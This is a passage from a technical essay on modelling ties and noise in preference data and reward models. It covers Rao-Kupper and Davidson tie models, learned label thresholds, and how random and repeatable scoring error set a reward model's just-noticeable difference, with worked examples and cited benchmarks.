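When the items are equal, each wins with probability 1/(1+θ), so they tie with probability (θ−1)/(θ+1). With θ = 2, each item wins a third of the time and they tie a third of the time. With θ = 3, they tie half the time, and the threshold is ln 3, which is also the 75% JND of the logistic noise. More generally, for any symmetric noise, equal items tie in half of all trials when the tie threshold equals the noise's 75% JND.

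Davidson (1970) began with a different requirement, Luce's choice axiom, under which the ratio between the two win probabilities should equal the ratio between the strengths. In the form used by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, the model is

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{\pi_a}{\pi_a+\pi_b+2\nu\sqrt{\pi_a\pi_b}}$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{\pi_a\pi_b}}{\pi_a+\pi_b+2\nu\sqrt{\pi_a\pi_b}}$$

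The parameter ν controls how common ties are but is not a threshold on the score gap. Equal items tie with probability ν/(1+ν), so ν = 1/2 gives the same 1/3 as θ = 2. Away from equality, the models differ:

| Score gap | Rao-Kupper: tie | Davidson: tie | Rao-Kupper: correct when not tied | Davidson: correct when not tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 31% | 79% | 73% |
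| 2 | 15% | 24% | 93% | 88% |
| 4 | 3% | 12% | 99% | 98% |

Ties disappear much faster in Rao and Kupper's model than in Davidson's. The last two columns matter to anyone who discards ties before training. In Davidson's model, the remaining answers follow the Bradley-Terry curve exactly. In Rao and Kupper's, they are more accurate than that curve predicts, because the judge avoids naming a winner when the perceived difference is small. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these answers would therefore underestimate the noise. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes the same contrast, noting that Davidson's model has separate parts for whether there is a winner and which item wins, while the threshold in Rao and Kupper's affects both.

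*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) uses both models to rank chatbots, whose comparisons often end in ties. An earlier approach counted each tie as half a win and half a loss. For Ben, this gives the same curve as if he had tossed a coin for each tie, so it loses the information needed to distinguish his threshold from his noise.

Chen and colleagues built both formulas into direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Adding closely matched pairs to the ordinary method made translations and summaries worse, but the two versions that model ties could use such pairs without the same drop in quality. Chen and colleagues did not estimate a threshold in these experiments. For translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and treated the two with the closest automatic quality scores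 as tied. They set θ to 3 and ν to 1, assuming that equally good responses tie half the time.

### Learning the threshold with the utilities

Other models estimate the utilities and the threshold together. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) does this for Luce's sharp threshold. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and here it represents uncertainty about the utility function. Each recorded preference keeps only the functions that put the winner's utility more than δ above the loser's, and each tie keeps only those that put the two utilities within δ of each other. In the tutorial's example, Alice compares 19 pairs of room temperatures, giving 17 preferences and two ties. The model then predicts with high probability that she prefers 20 degrees to 18, a pair she never compared, but leaves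 it uncertain whether she can tell 13 from 18.

This model has a threshold but no noise, so it can't fit a set of answers that contains even one inconsistency. If Alice prefers 20 degrees to 18 on Monday and calls them tied on Tuesday, no utility function fits both answers. For judges who must pick one option, Benavoli and Azzimonti model noise instead of a threshold, using a normal curve like Thurstone's. They note that its noise parameter plays a similar role to δ.

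*Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues, 2025) combines the two. Its method searches for the best settings of a process, such as food extrusion, by asking an expert to compare each new product with the previous one. The expert's answers follow the same rule as Ben's, and the method estimates γ along with the utilities. Confusingly, Erarslan and colleagues, like Benavoli and Azzimonti, call the tie threshold the just-noticeable difference, although it differs from the 75% point of the psychometric function and can vary independently of it.

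As with semiorders, the answers alone don't determine the unit of utility. They determine only ratios such as γ/σ, so Erarslan and colleagues set the noise σ to a constant. They found that varying this constant from a quarter to four times its default made little difference to how well the method found good settings. This is reassuring for optimisation, where the goal is only to identify the best product, but it doesn't give a threshold in rating points.

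A threshold can also be learned from choices without recorded ties. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) models decisions with several objectives in order of priority, such as a treatment's effectiveness and then its side effects. If two options differ by less than the threshold on the most important objective, the choice depends on the next one. The size of the threshold therefore affects which option is chosen, so the method can learn both the threshold and the noise from these choices. This only works if people do rank their objectives in this way.

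### A reward model that learns thresholds from graded labels

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) applies a Bradley-Terry model with ties to reward learning. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, train language reward models on graded labels from two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Annotators rate each pair of responses on a seven-level scale from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Zero means that the responses are about equal or that the annotator is unsure.

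Their most successful version has three positive thresholds, ζ₁, ζ₂ and ζ₃, and three negative ones that mirror them. These six thresholds divide the possible score gaps into seven intervals, one for each label. With Λ(t) = 1/(1+exp(−t)), the probability of the label +1, roughly "slightly better", is

$$P(z=1) = \Lambda(\zeta_2-\Delta r) - \Lambda(\zeta_1-\Delta r)$$

and the other labels work in the same way. Suppose the thresholds are 1, 3 and 5 and the score gap is 2. The probability of +1 is then 46%, compared with 22% each for 0 and +2 and 5% for +3. With labels for only "better", "equal" and "worse", this would be Rao and Kupper's model with ζ₁ = ln θ.

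The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's label. In the example, it is 0.77 for +1 and 3.05 for +3. Training adjusts the reward model and the thresholds together to reduce the total loss over all pairs, plus a penalty:

$$-\sum_i \ln P(z_i \mid \Delta r_i) + \lambda\sum_k \zeta_k^2$$

The penalty is necessary because the thresholds could otherwise grow forever. If every score gap in the training data already falls in the right interval, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. Afsharrad and colleagues proved this, and in their training runs the thresholds kept growing without the penalty and settled with it. The best settings had λ between 0.1 and 5.

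They tested the method on three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and compared it with three simpler ways of using graded labels. One of these requires a larger score gap for stronger preferences, with the gap sizes chosen by hand. Their main method had the highest average in 7 of 12 comparisons on RewardBench and RM-Bench, another benchmark of response pairs. Its results ranged from 3.9 percentage points below the best simpler method to 4.1 points above it. This is only modest evidence of an advantage, particularly since all the training runs used the same random seed.

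The method predicted the labels themselves better than the simpler methods did. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, it predicted the exact label for 30% and came within one level for 73%. When Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models with the simpler methods and added thresholds afterwards, the best results were 16% and 49%. On the HelpSteer2 pairs used for training, their method reached 60% and 96%, so its exact accuracy was about half as high on new pairs from the same dataset. On HelpSteer3 validation data, it reached about 55% and 85%.

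They also report less severe mistakes. When the method ranked the wrong response first on RewardBench, the average score gap was 0.5, compared with 3.8 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. They infer that the remaining errors were on ambiguous pairs. But the two models score on different scales, and the penalty on the thresholds also keeps the scores small. Some of the reduction could therefore come from a change of scale, so the result doesn't show that the utility differences were small.

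### Why these thresholds are not the resolution limit

The learned thresholds reflect how annotators use the labels. If annotators were told to use "about equal" more freely, ζ₁ would rise even if the reward model ordered every pair as before. Afsharrad and colleagues randomly moved every training label up or down by one level, except where the move would have taken it off the scale. The model trained on these labels averaged 84.6% on RewardBench, compared with 84.3% for the one trained on the original labels. The researchers attribute this to the thresholds absorbing the changes. Whatever the reason, a model can order responses about as accurately even when the labels that determine its thresholds change considerably.

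We also cannot recover the reward model's errors from the size of ζ₁. The loss assumes a fixed amount of noise between the score gap and the label, which includes both the annotators' inconsistency and the model's mistakes. A small ζ₁ could mean that annotators rarely declare ties, that they often disagree, or that the scores predict their labels poorly. ζ₁ also depends on λ, since a stronger penalty pulls all the thresholds towards zero.

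Finally, ζ₁ is a score gap, whereas a resolution limit is an amount of utility, so ζ₁ is closer to a tie tolerance. Suppose annotators label two programs as equal because both look correct, but one fails on an unusual input. A reward model might score the working program higher by less than ζ₁. A thorough set of software tests would show that the reward model ordered the pair correctly, even though there was no difference to detect according to the labels.

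## How noise in the scores sets the threshold

In Thurstone's model, the JND is about 0.95σ, where σ is the noise on each item. For a human labeler, σ is how much their impression of the same essay varies from one reading to the next. Most reward models give a response nearly the same score every time, so by this definition their σ would be close to zero and their resolution almost perfect. But they still rank many close pairs incorrectly, because their scores contain errors that repeat each time and so don't count toward σ.

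Noise in a reward model has to include every part of the score that doesn't reflect utility, even parts that stay the same when the model scores the same response again.

### Random noise and repeatable error

We can't observe this error directly, but we can reveal parts of it by changing something that shouldn't affect the score:

| Change | Variation it reveals | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
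| Score the same response again | Rounding, batching, randomly sampled reasoning | Everything the model learned |
| Train the model again with a new random seed | Random starting weights, order of the training data | Errors from the training data or the base model |
| Reword the response | Reactions to wording and format | Reactions to features that survive rewording, such as length |

Variation between scorings of the same response is random noise. All other error in a single trained reward model is repeatable, because the weights don't change between scorings. For example, if the random seed used in training produced a model that scores short poems too low, it will do so every time.

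Whether an error is random noise or repeatable also depends on how people run the model. A GPU usually scores several responses at once, in a batch, and the batch size can slightly change each score. The change is random noise if the batches vary, but repeatable error if a response is always in the same batch.

### From noise to the JND

For one prompt, we can write the score of a response y as

$$r(y) = s\,u(y) + c + f(y) + e$$

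Here s is the model's sensitivity, the number of score points that one point of utility adds, and c is the prompt's arbitrary constant. The repeatable error f(y) has a standard deviation of $\sigma_f$ across responses. The random noise e takes a new value each time the model scores a response and has a standard deviation of $\sigma_r$.

If a is better than b by Δu, subtracting their scores removes the constant:

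$$\Delta r = s\,\Delta u + (f_a - f_b) + (e_a - e_b)$$

Assume that both kinds of error are normally distributed and independent across responses. Their variances then add up, so the noise in the score gap has a variance of $2(\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_r^2)$, and the psychometric function is

$$\psi(\Delta u) = \Phi\left(\frac{s\,\Delta u}{\sqrt{2(\sigma_f^2+\sigma_r^2)}}\right)$$

This is Thurstone's curve with $\sigma = \sqrt{\sigma_f^2+\sigma_r^2}/s$, so

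$$\text{JND} = 0.954\,\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_f^2+\sigma_r^2}}{s}$$

Doubling every score doubles the sensitivity s and the noise terms $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_r$, so the JND stays the same. The noise alone therefore doesn't determine the JND. A model with a noise of 0.1 has a larger JND than one with a noise of 1 if the first model's scores are 20 times less sensitive to utility.

Suppose that s = 1, $\sigma_f$ = 0.8 and $\sigma_r$ = 0.6. The total noise is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1, so the JND is 0.95. If we score each response n times and average the results, the variance of the random noise falls to $\sigma_r^2/n$, but the repeatable error stays the same:

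| Scorings per response | JND |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 0.76 |

Averaging two scorings instead of one gives almost half of the possible reduction in the JND, but the JND never falls below 0.76, however many scorings are averaged. Among pairs that differ by half a point, the model misranks 36% with one scoring. More averaging makes each pair's order more stable, but even with unlimited scorings the model would still misrank 33%.

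Scoring the same responses again measures $\sigma_r$ but not $\sigma_f$. In this example, using $\sigma_r$ alone would give a JND of 0.57 instead of 0.95. For a model with no random noise, it would give a JND of zero.

The assumption of independence can fail when similar responses share some of their error, as in Thurstone's general model. If their repeatable errors have a correlation of 0.5, the JND in the example falls from 0.95 to 0.79.

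Repeatable error can also be correlated with utility. Suppose the model adds half a point to the score for every 100 words, and in some test set each additional point of utility comes with 100 more words. If utility itself adds half a point to the score, the sensitivity will appear to be 1. On pairs of equal length it is 0.5, so with the same noise the JND is twice as large.

### Noise from arithmetic and batching

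Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. BF16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, keeps only 7 bits for the fractional part of a number, compared with 10 in FP16, another 16-bit format. In BF16, adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives 1.0078, but adding 0.0016 and 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1. GPUs may group additions differently depending on the batch size and the hardware, so the same input can produce slightly different outputs.

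Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much this affects text generation. They ran four language models with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always choosing the most probable next word to avoid deliberate randomness. In BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition still had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations, but in the 32-bit format FP32 it didn't vary.

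Such large differences arise because small errors can change which word is most probable, and once one word differs, everything after it can differ too. In one example, "know" had a probability of 50% and "have" 44% in one run, but in another run "have" was ahead by a hundredth of a percentage point. An ordinary reward model doesn't amplify errors in this way, because it returns a number without writing anything. A language-model judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a score could be as unstable as the models in this experiment. If the judge also picks its words at random according to their probabilities, its verdicts will vary even with exact arithmetic.

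Some judges compare the probabilities of two answers, "A" and "B", without writing any reasoning. For these judges, measuring changes in the probabilities makes more sense than measuring changes in the text. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) takes this approach to language models in general.

Low precision also rounds the score itself. Between 4 and 8, BF16 can only represent multiples of 1/32, so scores of 5.00 and 5.01 both become 5.00.

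Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* shows that software faults can add much more noise to a language reward model's scores than rounding does. The developers of RewardBench ran tests after a user reported that a reward model's accuracy on one dataset rose from 42.9% to 48.0% when the batch size went from 1 to 3. They put five copies of the same text into one batch. A reward model based on GPT-NeoX gave all five a score of −1.11. One based on DeBERTa, an older language model, gave them −1.98, −2.71, −2.59, −2.74 and −2.57, because the software did not handle batches correctly for DeBERTa and gave no warning. The largest difference between the copies was 0.77, which corresponds under the Bradley-Terry formula to a 68% probability that one copy is preferred to the other.

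The developers found other faults in how the software prepared the text. For example, it sometimes cut off the marker at the end of a response, where many reward models produce their score. Before they fixed the text processing, the accuracy of the model in the user's report differed by 4.6 percentage points between batch sizes of 1 and 5. Afterwards, it varied by at most 1.4 points across five batch sizes.

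Even a strong model that the developers considered correctly implemented changed in accuracy with batch size. On 985 pairs, its accuracy was 76.4% at a batch size of 1, 77.1% at 5 and 77.6% at 20. The total increase is 11 pairs, which very small changes in the scores could explain. The average score gap is 2.6, but if the gaps are roughly normally distributed, about 17 of the 985 pairs have a gap within 0.1 of zero.

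An older model with an average gap of only 0.8 gained 10 pairs over the same range of batch sizes, almost the same as the stronger model. These results therefore don't show that models with larger average gaps are less sensitive to this noise, though Interconnects plausibly suggests that they should be. The post concludes that an error of 1 to 3% is unavoidable in most accuracy results. A one-point leaderboard difference between two reward models could therefore disappear on a different computer.

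### Scoring the same images ten times

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* did not test reward models, and the RewardBench tests report average accuracy rather than repeated scores for each pair. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, did score the same pairs repeatedly, although their reward model rates images instead of text. It uses part of a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove random noise from pictures. Before scoring an image, the method adds random noise to a compressed version of it, so the score is different each time. Liu and colleagues scored 1,000 pairs ten times at each of five noise levels:

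| Added noise | Verdicts that differ from the majority for the pair | Average score gap | Standard deviation of a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 2.3% | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 2.9% | 1.25 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 6.3% | 1.41 | 0.47 |

(The last column is the square root of the reported average variance.) The scores became much noisier from the first row to the last, but the average gap also grew, so most verdicts stayed the same. Liu and colleagues conclude that the scores are reliable. They are repeatable, but at its default noise level of 0.4, the model agrees with the human labels on only 75% of the pairs in the dataset from which the 1,000 came. Taking the majority verdict from many scorings could change at most about 2.3% of the verdicts, so nearly all of the disagreement with the labels must come from repeatable error or from errors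 in the labels.

The settings with the least random noise in the scores weren't the most accurate. Accuracy was highest at image noise levels between 0.3 and 0.7 and lower for almost clean images. If we judged the model's resolution by how consistent its verdicts are, we would choose the wrong setting.

Liu and colleagues also tried combining information from three noise levels before producing a score. This raised average accuracy across four test sets from 71.5% to 72.5%. They also trained a comparison version that assumed the same uncertainty at every noise level, and its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 70.4% when they combined the levels. They attribute the improvement to different information at different noise levels. Averaging repeated scores at a single level would not have this advantage.

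### Variation between retrained models

Two reward models trained on the same data can still give different scores. The layer that produces the score usually starts from random weights (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*), and the training data is usually shuffled. A larger dataset or longer training might make these differences matter less, but preference datasets are small compared with the text used to train language models, and reward models often see each pair only a few times.

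Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models with the same data and settings. They then measured how much the models' scores varied on each pair in RewardBench, on a scale from 1 to 20. If the models' errors were independent between the two responses in a pair, and equally large for both, the variance of the score gap would be twice that of a single score. It was actually much smaller:

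| RewardBench category | Variance of the preferred response's score | Variance of the gap if independent | Measured variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 8.44 | 2.37 |
| Chat Hard | 4.95 | 9.90 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 11.12 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 9.42 | 0.09 |

Most of the variation therefore affects both responses in a pair equally, as the arbitrary constant for each prompt does, so the variance of single scores is a poor measure of how small a difference the model can detect. The variance of the gap between the two scores is more useful. The gap has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points for ordinary chat and 0.3 for reasoning.

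We can't tell from these figures how often the ten models ranked a pair differently. Models with gaps of −0.1 and 0.1 points rank a pair in opposite orders, even though their gaps are much closer together than gaps of 6 and 9 points, which give the same ranking. The low variance for reasoning is especially hard to interpret. Many of these pairs contain almost identical programs, so the variance may be low because all the gaps are small. The models may also all be making the same mistake.

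The variance of the gap also differed between pairs. For reasoning, the mean was 0.09 but the median was only 0.01, so a minority of pairs varied much more than the rest. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that assuming the same noise level for all responses is unrealistic.

### Why ensembles and dropout miss part of the error

Training several copies of a reward model and measuring how much they disagree misses the errors that the copies share. If the labelers preferred long responses, all the copies will probably overrate long responses, and their agreement will make the scores look more certain than they are.

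The repeatable error has a part g that all copies share and a part h that differs between them. In the example above, $\sigma_f^2$ is 0.64. Suppose 0.48 of it comes from g and 0.16 from h. If ten copies each score a response once, their disagreement reflects h and the random noise, which have a combined variance of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Calculating the JND for a single copy from this disagreement alone would give 0.69, but the actual JND is 0.95.

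Averaging the ten copies' scores improves the resolution. The variance of the average is 0.48 + 0.52/10 = 0.53, which gives a JND of 0.70. This is lower than the limit of 0.76 for repeated scoring with a single copy, because part of the error that repeats within one copy varies between retrained copies and so averages out. Even with unlimited copies, the JND couldn't fall below 0.66.

Disagreement between copies of a reward model is less informative when the copies have more in common. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models share the same language model and differ only in the final layer, which has 2,048 trainable weights per copy. The variance of their scores for a response ranged from 3 to 14, so even this small part of the network can cause considerable disagreement. But if the shared language model represents a correct and a flawed proof in the same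 way, each copy will give the two proofs equal scores, and the copies' score gaps will show no disagreement.

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, has a similar limitation. It is usually used only during training. If we leave it on while scoring, the same response gets a different score each time, and some methods use this variation to decide which responses to treat as tied. This takes less compute than training several models, but all the scores come from one set of trained weights, so a preference for long responses that runs through the whole network would remain whichever parts are off. Dropout also adds noise that is absent in normal use, so the variation doesn't measure $\sigma_r$ either.

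Disagreement may be more useful for finding unusual responses. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) compares two reward models trained with different seeds on preferences from a third model, whose scores are treated as the true quality. For ordinary responses, the correlation between their disagreement and the true quality was only −0.05. For responses generated to make the models disagree, it was −0.70, so greater disagreement was a sign of lower quality. Neither correlation measures how well disagreement predicts the size of the models' errors, which a JND would require. But the results do suggest that a large disagreement is a useful warning, while a small one is little help in judging which of two ordinary responses is better.

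### Rewording the response

Repeatable error is easier to see if we change the text in a way that shouldn't matter. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 such changes to the pairs in RewardBench. Some used fixed templates, such as putting quotation marks around the prompt and response. Others imitated natural variation with paraphrases, typing errors or repeated translation into Spanish and back. A third group targeted particular subjects, for example by renaming the variables in a program. Because some changes might justifiably lower a response's score, Wu and colleagues mainly tested whether the preferred response still scored higher after they changed both responses.

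They tested ten leading models, seven that score each response and three that compare two responses. Accuracy fell substantially for both types, sometimes to below 50%. For 18 of the 28 changes, the scoring model that was most accurate on the original pairs was no longer the best of the seven. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses the same tests to compare training methods for reward models based on Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5.

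Formatting alone can change a reward model's scores. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every correct solution has its final answer in a box, while every incorrect one has it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to 73% in one case. Scores fell for correct solutions and rose for incorrect ones.

We can use these figures to estimate how much the format contributed. Assume that the box adds a fixed bonus b, and that the rest of the score gap is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation τ. Taking the original accuracy as exactly 95%, we get

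$$\frac{m+b}{\tau} = 1.645 \qquad\qquad \frac{m-b}{\tau} = 0.613$$

So m is 1.13τ and b is 0.52τ, which means the format bonus is almost half as large as the average contribution of everything else. If both solutions used the same format, the accuracy would be about 87%. The original benchmark overstated the model's accuracy because the format, which is unrelated to correctness, always favored the right answer. Rescoring the same solutions, even thousands of times, would not have revealed this.

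The drop in accuracy is only an indirect measure of $\sigma_f$. Encoding the prompt in a simple cipher, another of the 28 changes, might make it harder for the model to recognise quality, which would lower s instead of adding error. A paraphrase may also change the meaning slightly. We could estimate $\sigma_f$ more directly by writing several careful paraphrases of each response and measuring the standard deviation of their scores. This would capture the error that depends on wording, but it would miss, for instance, a preference for long responses if all the paraphrases are equally long. Averaging the paraphrases' scores should also reduce the JND, possibly below the limit for repeated scoring of the original text.

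Wu and colleagues used paraphrases in training instead. Their loss adds a penalty when a response y and its paraphrase ỹ get different scores, where t is the target score from the training data:

$$\big(r(y)-t\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(y)-r(\tilde y)\big)^2$$

With α = 10, accuracy on the altered pairs improved in three of four categories. But accuracy on the original pairs fell in all of them:

| Category | Ordinary training: original | Ordinary training: altered | With penalty: original | With penalty: altered |
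|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Such a penalty reduces the repeatable error, but it could backfire if it also reduces the sensitivity s, because the JND depends on the ratio between them. A model that gave every response the same score would incur no penalty but couldn't distinguish any responses. The lower accuracy on the original pairs might come from lower sensitivity or from weaker reliance on features that happened to favor the right answer. The second explanation is plausible for at least some of the drop, because the model with the penalty also selected better responses. When each model chose the best of 64 responses, or chose responses for further training, a language-model judge preferred the results of the model with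 the penalty in up to 59% of comparisons.

### What unequal noise does to a semiorder

So far, we have assumed that every response's score is equally noisy. If a preference requires a score gap larger than some multiple of the noise, the required gap is the same for every pair and the preferences form a semiorder. Banerjee and colleagues found that the noise varies between responses, so a developer might reasonably require larger gaps for noisier responses.

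Suppose a preference between responses i and j requires their scores to differ by more than one standard deviation of the noise in that difference, √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²). Responses a and b score 1.5 and 0, each with a noise standard deviation of 1. Responses c and d score 0.8 and 0.7, with no noise.

| Pair | Score gap | Required gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1.5 | 1.41 | a beats b |
| c and d | 0.1 | 0 | c beats d |
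| a and c | 0.7 | 1 | Tie |
| a and d | 0.8 | 1 | Tie |
| c and b | 0.8 | 1 | Tie |
| d and b | 0.7 | 1 | Tie |

This is the 2+2 pattern, which rules out interval orders as well as semiorders. Because a ties with d and c ties with b, while c beats d and a beats b, the responses' ranges from ℓ to h would have to satisfy

$$\ell(a) \leq h(d) < \ell(c) \leq h(b) < \ell(a)$$

which would put the lower end of a's range below itself. The noise doesn't have to be exactly zero for this to happen. The pattern is the same if c and d each have a noise of 0.05.

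The conflict arises because independent errors partly cancel, so the noise in the gap between a and b is only 1.41, while their noise levels sum to 2. If each response had a range extending one standard deviation above and below its score, a could beat b only if the gap exceeded that sum. Requiring a gap greater than σᵢ + σⱼ would restore the interval order by making a and b tie, but two equally noisy responses would then need a gap 41% larger than before.

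The 2+2 pattern also depends on how certain the developer wants to be. If a normal distribution around each score describes what we know about the response, the probability that a is better than b is 86%, and the four tied pairs have probabilities of 76% or 79%. If the developer required only 75%, there would be no ties, and the order would be a, c, d, b. The pattern appears only if the required probability is between about 79% and 86%.

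Unequal noise also makes a single JND less informative. Suppose the sensitivity is 1, and the responses have a noise of 0.3 in half of the test pairs and 1.5 in the other half. The JND is 0.29 for the first half and 1.43 for the second. For all the pairs together, it is 0.54, which describes neither half. A normal curve with a JND of 0.54 would reach 95% accuracy at a utility difference of 1.3, but the combined pairs reach it only at 2.7.

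## Test pairs with known utility differences

Measuring a JND takes pairs of responses whose utilities differ by a known amount on an outside scale. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions whether simple choices between two responses can supply such a scale, since there may be no meaningful number behind them beyond their order. There are five main candidates:

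| Source | What one unit means | Are equal steps equal in value? | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded preferences | One level, such as from "slightly better" to "better" | Unknown, and annotators may use the levels differently | Disagreement, careless labels |
| Averaged ratings | One point on the rating scale | Often not | Too few raters, uneven use of the scale |
| Requirements met | One more requirement | Only if all requirements matter equally | Accidental differences in length or style |
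| Program checks | A right answer instead of a wrong one, or one more test passed | Not for tests, since some failures are worse than others | Gaps in the tests |
| A stronger reward model | One point of its score | Equal in predicted log odds, but perhaps not in quality | Its own errors, which the tested model may share |

### Graded preferences

HelpSteer2 has both ratings and graded preferences for the same pairs, so we can compare the two scales. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had three to five annotators rate each response on a five-point scale, then choose the better response in each pair and say whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Each pair's label is the average of the three most similar preferences, rounded to a whole number. Annotators couldn't declare a tie, so a label of 0, which 22% of pairs received, means that they disagreed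 (−1, −1 and 1, for example).

Preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with differences in helpfulness ratings. But annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. We can't assume that responses with equal ratings have equal utility, because a five-point scale is too coarse to record small differences. The ratings differed by one point for 58% of slight preferences, and by three or four points for 93% of strong ones. This is roughly what we would expect if the steps of the preference scale were equal, but the steps of the rating scale may be unequal too.

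The levels may also mean different things to different annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same levels for over 40,000 pairs. The most common labels were near "better" in either direction for general, scientific and programming prompts, but near 0 for multilingual prompts. A different company supplied the multilingual annotators, and the researchers suspect that the company used for the other prompts trained its annotators to give stronger judgments. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts were easier.

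Neither explanation fits all the data. The first company also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2, where labels near 0 were the most common. The programming prompts came from the same collection as the multilingual ones. Whatever the cause, we can't assume that "better" stands for the same utility difference throughout the dataset.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes an audit of these labels. Stronger preferences better predicted which response another annotator would choose, so the levels carry information about strength. The audit could not establish that the levels are equally spaced, or determine whether a strong preference reflects a large utility difference or a moderate one that is easy to see.

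Agreement between annotators is another possible measure of preference strength. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to learn which preferences were stronger as well as which response won. Using agreement among four annotators raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Using the annotators' own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" raised it by only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance, and response times performed poorly. Agreement therefore seems the most informative of the three, but four annotators can distinguish only a few levels of it, and those levels have no obvious unit.

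### Accuracy by preference strength

Researchers rarely break down the accuracy of text reward models by preference strength. The clearest example is *Llama 2* (2023), in which Meta grouped test pairs by how strongly annotators preferred one response. The reward models were most accurate on pairs labeled "significantly better" and gradually became less accurate as the preference weakened to "negligibly better" or "unsure".

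We would expect this shape from a psychometric function, but the four categories have no common unit. Some of the fall in accuracy also probably comes from less reliable labels on the close pairs rather than from the reward models.

More recent results are less direct. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) found lower accuracy on the harder of its two test sets, which requires finer distinctions. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports accuracy on human preferences between similar responses. Four reward models it tested scored between 59% and 63% on these pairs, and in the same range on pairs with English prompts. Similar responses were therefore not much harder to rank, so similarity is a poor substitute for a small utility difference.

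### Averaged ratings

A single rating is often too noisy to serve as a reference. *Poolwise* gives the reliability of one rater in HelpSteer2 as 0.62 for helpfulness and 0.26 for coherence. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses. If a single rating has reliability ρ and raters make independent errors, the average of k ratings has a reliability of

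$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Three raters would raise the reliability to 0.83 for helpfulness but only to 0.51 for coherence. With ten raters, the reliability for coherence would still be only 0.78.

Averaging ratings doesn't make the steps between them equal. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), annotators rated research questions from 1 to 5 on effort, evidence and grounding, and over 85% of the ratings were either 1 or 5. When ratings cluster at the extremes like this, an average of 3 usually means that raters disagreed, not that the response was mediocre. An increase from 3 to 4 means that a quarter of the raters switched from 1 to 5.

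Rating responses separately may still give more consistent labels than comparing them. For *SoliReward* (2025), five annotators labeled generated videos both ways, and they agreed more on yes-or-no labels for single videos than on choices between two videos. But more consistent labels don't necessarily give a finer scale, because two videos that both get a "yes" are labeled the same.

### Speech ratings as test pairs

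The most detailed results on close pairs come from research on speech. Researchers usually measure the quality of synthetic speech with a mean opinion score (MOS), the average rating that listeners give a recording on a fixed scale. In *From Scores to Preferences*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used these ratings to build MOS-RMBench, a benchmark for speech reward models.

They converted recordings from six datasets to the same audio format and removed those with unreliable ratings. Where possible, they paired recordings with the same words but different speakers or systems, or the same speaker or system but different words. They labeled the recording with the higher mean opinion score (MOS) as preferred. Both recordings in a pair came from the same dataset, since a 4 in one listening test may not mean the same as a 4 in another.

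The best scalar reward model, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, ranked 80% of pairs correctly. Cao and colleagues sorted the pairs in each dataset by the difference in MOS and divided them into equal-sized groups. Even this model ranked 40% or more of the pairs incorrectly in the groups with the smallest differences, but error rates fell sharply as the difference grew.

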